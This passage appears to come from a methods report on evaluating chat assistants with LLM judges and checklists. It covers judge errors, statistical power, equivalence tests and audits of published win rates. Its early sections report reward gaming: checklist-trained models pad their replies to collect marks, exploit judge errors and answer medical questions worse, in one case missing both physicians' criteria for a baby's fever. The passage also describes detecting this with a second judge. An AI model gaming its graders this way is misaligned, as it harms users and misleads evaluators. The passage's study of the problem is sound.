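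In 36% of its mistakes, the judge accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion with several parts. A judge could easily make the same mistake on WildBench's item about beautiful language, poetic language and extensive vocabulary. In most of the other mistakes, the judge gave credit for something the reply only implied, or for a related point instead of the required one.

The checklists were incomplete, so a better judge didn't solve the problem. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the assistant trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the checklist. Without the checklist, the same panel preferred the untrained assistant on 78.4%. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

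Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the criteria were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on things a reply should contain, and under 9% was on correctness or things to avoid. Replies therefore gained marks by adding material and lost few for errors or padding. None of the six published WildBench items for the G20 essay is a check for faults either.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine. Training Qwen3-4B on checklists raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the reply makes the right decision for the user. After training, the model wrote four times as much. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

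The paper attributes much of the loss to adding up marks, which lets a reply that misses an emergency make up the marks with several easy pieces of advice. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when a reply met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the replies by 42% recovered almost none of it.

The damage didn't extend to every subject. Two judges compared the trained and untrained models without a checklist, and in writing both preferred the trained model in almost every comparison. In dialogue, one judge preferred the untrained model in 24% of comparisons and the other in 45%, which is close enough to 50% to call a tie. Training on checklists may therefore be less harmful for ordinary chat than for medicine, where one omission can make a long reply useless. Both judges are models, though, and could share a bias toward the style that training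 produced.

Evaluators can check for gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family mark the same replies every 20 training steps, and tracks how often it rejects items that the training judge marked as satisfied. The warning sign is a rise in these rejections during training, so a constant difference in strictness between the judges doesn't matter. This catches an assistant that exploits the training judge's mistakes, but not one that exploits gaps in the checklist, since both judges use the same list.

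Suh and colleagues avoided the most direct form of the problem by rewarding overall helpfulness and testing with different judges. The risk would be greater for an assistant trained with RLCF, whose 130,000 training checklists come from WildChat, the source of WildBench's conversations. A high WildBench satisfaction rate for that assistant would mainly show that it had learned to satisfy checklists of this kind. To find out whether its replies were better, evaluators would need to have people compare them, or at least use a judge that wasn't given the checklist.

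## How small a difference can be detected, and what papers report

RPUser1's 50.6% win rate in the user study could mean that training against it produced no gain, or that about 90 participants were too few to detect a small one. To tell which, we need to know the smallest difference the study could have detected.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the chance that it gives a significant result when the true difference is a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and the *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference for which the test has that power.

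A win rate differs significantly from 50% at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. If the true lead were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed lead would fall short about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. A normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true lead $\delta$ therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors larger:

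$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad n = \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single conversation's score, the same one that the Wald interval uses. In the example with 480 wins, 160 ties and 360 losses it is 0.206, which gives these numbers.

| True win rate | Conversations for 80% power | Power with WildBench's 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 650 | 94% |
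| 53% | 1,800 | 56% |
| 52% | 4,050 | 29% |
| 51% | 16,200 | 11% |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of conversations. With 1,024 conversations, the minimum detectable difference is 4.0 points.

A study can still detect smaller leads, but less reliably. For example, a study using WildBench would detect a 3-point lead 56% of the time. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes smaller effects as "more often missed than found".

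When power is low, significant results also overstate the true difference. With 1,024 conversations, a win rate has to reach about 52.8% to be significant. If A's true win rate is 51%, any significant result in its favour will show a lead at least about 2.8 times the true one.

A test whose result is only just significant is too small to detect a true gap of the observed size with 80% power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. Reaching 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

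Evaluators should collect enough votes to detect the smallest lead that would matter to them. Lee instead suggests basing the number of votes on a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, but a pilot that small estimates the win rate imprecisely. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 70%. The study would need about 730 votes for 90% power if the true rate were 56%, but about 2,900 if it were 53%.

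General-purpose power calculators are also easy to misuse. In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. The comparison needs 1,028 questions, but with three of five formulas and tools, a natural mistake in adjusting the output for the correlation gives 515. For win rates with ties, it is safer to put the variance directly into the formula above.

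### What raises the number

The formula assumes independent conversations, a fixed judge and a single comparison. If people make several choices in each conversation, the evaluator has to multiply the required number of choices by the design effect. The bootstrap interval in the user study by Suh and colleagues already reflects any dependence. For RPUser1 against the untrained assistant, that interval implies a standard error of 2.1 points and a minimum detectable difference of 6.0 points. If people chose RPUser1 52.7% of the time, a lead half as large as its WildBench lead, the study would have needed about 450 participants for that pair.

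Variation between judges is a harder problem, because more conversations don't reduce it. Suppose A's win rate varies from one judge to another with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the evaluator averages the results of $k$ judges. For a claim about judges in general, the minimum detectable difference becomes

$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{k}}.$$

The table assumes that $\tau$ is 1 percentage point. The column for clustered choices also assumes a fixed judge, five choices per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between choices in the same conversation.

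| Lead to detect | Independent, fixed judge | Clustered choices | One judge, $\tau$ = 1 | Three judges, $\tau$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 650 | 1,170 | 950 | 720 |
| 3 points | 1,800 | 3,240 | 14,100 | 2,540 |
| 2 points | 4,050 | 7,290 | Impossible | 11,700 |

With one judge, adding conversations can't give 80% power to detect a lead below 2.8 points. Variation between training runs also sets a limit that more conversations can't remove if the claim is about a training method rather than one trained assistant.

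Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the number of conversations needed, by about 70% at 80% power for the strictest threshold in Holm's correction with ten comparisons (0.005 instead of 0.05).

### When satisfaction rates need fewer

An assistant's satisfaction rate varies between WildBench conversations with a standard deviation of about 32 points. To detect a gap of 3 points between two assistants, an evaluator would need about 1,790 conversations per assistant if the two answered different conversations. If both answer the same conversations, the number falls to 890 when their rates correlate at 0.5, and to 450 when they correlate at 0.75. Kotawala found a similar reduction on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, where pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

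These numbers are not directly comparable with the 1,800 conversations for a 3-point lead in win rate, because a one-point gap in satisfaction corresponds to a larger lead in win rate. In Suh and colleagues' results, each point of satisfaction gained over the untrained assistant came with about two points of win rate. If the margins between two assistants are normally distributed with the 22-point standard deviation estimated earlier, a 3-point lead in win rate corresponds to a satisfaction gap of about 1.65 points. Detecting that gap takes about 1,390 conversations, 23% fewer than detecting the lead in win rate. A few very large margins could eliminate this advantage, because they raise the standard deviation without changing the win rate much. If the standard deviation were above about 25 points, comparing satisfaction rates would take more conversations than comparing win rates.

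Collecting several replies to each conversation makes it possible to detect smaller differences when replies vary a lot. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

A non-significant result may mean that the two assistants are equally good or that the study was too small to detect a difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used 400 examples to test ways to reduce judges' biases, recommends interpreting such results as "no evidence of effect at n=400".

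To show that two assistants are practically equal, an evaluator needs an *equivalence test*. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain the most common version, two one-sided tests. The evaluator chooses a margin within which any difference is too small to matter, then tests in each direction whether the data rule out a difference beyond it. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

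Take RPUser1's win rate of 50.6%, with a 95% interval from 46.5% to 54.9%, and a margin of 3 points.

1. The margin covers win rates from 47% to 53%.
2. The 95% interval is 8.4 points wide, so the standard error is 8.4/(2 × 1.96), or 2.14 points.
3. The 90% interval is 50.6% ± 1.645 × 2.14, or 47.1% to 54.1%.
4. The lower limit is just inside the margin, but the upper limit is outside it.

The result is inconclusive. The study barely rules out that RPUser1 is worse by 3 points or more (p ≈ 0.05), and it doesn't rule out that it is better by that much (p ≈ 0.13). It also doesn't show that either assistant is better, because the 95% interval contains 50%.

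*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* stresses that difference tests and equivalence tests are separate, so both, only one, or neither can succeed. The table shows all four cases, again with a margin of 3 points. The second and fourth rows are invented, and the fourth is the earlier example with 480 wins, 360 losses and 9,160 ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 90% interval | Different from 50%? | Within 3 points of 50%? |
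|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPUser1 against Initial, people | 50.6% | 47.1–54.1% | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4,000 conversations, 16% ties | 50.3% | 49.1–51.5% | Unclear | Yes |
| SFTUser against Initial, people | 58.1% | 55.0–61.2% | Yes | No |
| 10,000 conversations, 92% ties | 50.6% | 50.4–50.8% | Yes | Yes |

The first and last rows have the same win rate but support different conclusions. In the last row, A is almost certainly better, but by too little to matter under this margin.

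Showing equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a difference as large as the margin. If RPUser1 and the untrained assistant were exactly equal, the user study would have needed about 390 participants for an 80% chance of showing that they were equivalent within 3 points. If RPUser1's true win rate were 51%, the study would have needed about 640.

Evaluators should choose the margin before they see the results. With a margin of 4.2 points instead of 3, the same user study would have shown equivalence. Tomek and colleagues note that there is no universal rule for choosing a margin, so evaluators have to justify theirs. For a chat assistant, the margin might be the smallest gain that would justify switching.

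Claims of equivalence often lack a stated margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also shows that a small net difference can hide many disagreements on individual questions. Two compressed versions of one model differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy on 1,000 mathematics questions, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. In a comparison of chat assistants, the share of ties helps reveal such disagreements.

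Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 questions to show with 80% power that these two versions are equivalent within 2 points. The correct number is about 3,780. The formula Singh uses gives each of the two one-sided tests a 20% chance of failing, so one or the other fails about 40% of the time even if the models are equal.

### The improvements that papers report

Anand compared published improvements with the differences that judged benchmarks can detect. Anand drew 320 papers from a collection of 628 published between 2024 and 2026. Of these, 227 used a judge to compare systems, and they yielded 53 usable improvements in win rate.

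The median of the 53 improvements was 7.0 points. With one judge, Anand's threshold for telling two systems apart was 19.1 points with 30 prompts, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. 37 of the improvements (70%) were smaller than the threshold at their benchmark's usual size. With two judges, the threshold fell to 7.5 points with 500 prompts, and 27 improvements (51%) were below the two-judge thresholds.

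A threshold of 10.1 points may seem surprisingly high. For 500 conversations with the variance in our example, the Wald interval extends only 4.0 points to either side. Most of the discrepancy comes from variation between judges. Anand's formula is

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance of one system's score and the factor of 2 is there because the comparison involves two systems. In the side-by-side experiment, the part of this variance that comes from judges favouring different systems was 0.0011. On its own, that part gives a threshold of 9.2 points, even with unlimited prompts. Without it, the threshold at 500 prompts would be about 4.2 points, close to the half-width of the simple interval.

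A typical 7-point improvement is therefore large enough to be significant for one judge, but not to support a claim that judges in general would prefer the new system. A true difference equal to the 10.1-point threshold would be significant only about half the time, and 80% power would require a true difference of about 14.4 points.

The estimate of judge variation is rough, because it comes from four judges, 11 systems and 19 prompts. With unlimited prompts, the threshold would be 5.1 points using only the results with the tested system shown first, and 12.6 points if those results were also limited to current models. Anand also cautions that these thresholds come from one set of prompts, judges and a single baseline, while the 53 improvements come from other evaluations. The 70% is therefore a sign that many published improvements are small compared with the likely error, but it is not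 a count of false claims.

The comparison is closer for MT-Bench because Anand measured its threshold directly. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements in the audit were below that threshold. The median improvement was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the threshold was 0.54 points with the benchmark's 80 questions. However, the panel used to measure the threshold included a deliberately weak judge, which probably made the threshold higher.

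The audit also recorded what the 227 papers disclosed.

| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of presentation order | 15.9% |

A language model coded the papers, and a person who had not seen its answers checked 30 of them. The two agreed on 88% of the entries. The figure for repetition is probably too high, because the coding also counted repeated calls that only swapped the order of the replies. The figure for presentation order may make the papers look worse than they are, since order doesn't matter when judges score each reply separately.

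### A model results paragraph

Chandrahas's software summarises a comparison in one line that gives the difference, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of items. That is enough for many tests with right and wrong answers, but a comparison of chat assistants needs more detail. Here is a full report of the 480-160-360 example, with the remaining details invented.

> Assistants A and B each wrote one reply to the same 1,000 conversations, which came from 1,000 different users. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 separately marked every checklist item once for each reply, and we used the majority verdict on each item. The assistant that satisfied more items won the conversation. A won 480 conversations, tied 160 and lost 360. Counting each tie as half a win, A's win rate is 56.0% (95% Wald interval 53.2% to 58.8%, with one observation per conversation). On average, A satisfied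 58.1% of the items in a conversation and B satisfied 54.8%, a paired difference of 3.3 points (95% interval 1.9 to 4.7). Before the test, we chose 3 points above 50% as the smallest lead in win rate that would matter. The test had 80% power to detect a lead of 4.0 points. The intervals don't cover the choice of judges or variation between training runs, since we trained each assistant once.

Leaving out any of these details would leave a gap.

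| Missing detail | What a reader could not work out |
|---|---|
| Counts | Whether A lost 36% of the conversations or almost none, and what the win rate would be under another tie rule |
| Tie rule | Whether a reported 56% means a 6-point lead or, with ties as non-wins, a much larger one |
| Interval method | Whether "± 2.8" is a standard error or the half-width of an interval, and whether the calculation allowed for ties |
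| Unit of analysis | Whether the 1,000 results came from 1,000 conversations or from 200 conversations with five turns each, which could widen the interval to ± 3.8 points |
| Judges | Whether a judge belongs to the same model family as an assistant or helped to train it, and how to repeat the marking |
| Number of runs | Whether the result describes one trained assistant or the training method, and whether the interval covers new replies |

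Singh also recommends publishing the result for every test item. For a checklist comparison, this means releasing each judge's mark on each checklist item, so that readers can redo the analysis.
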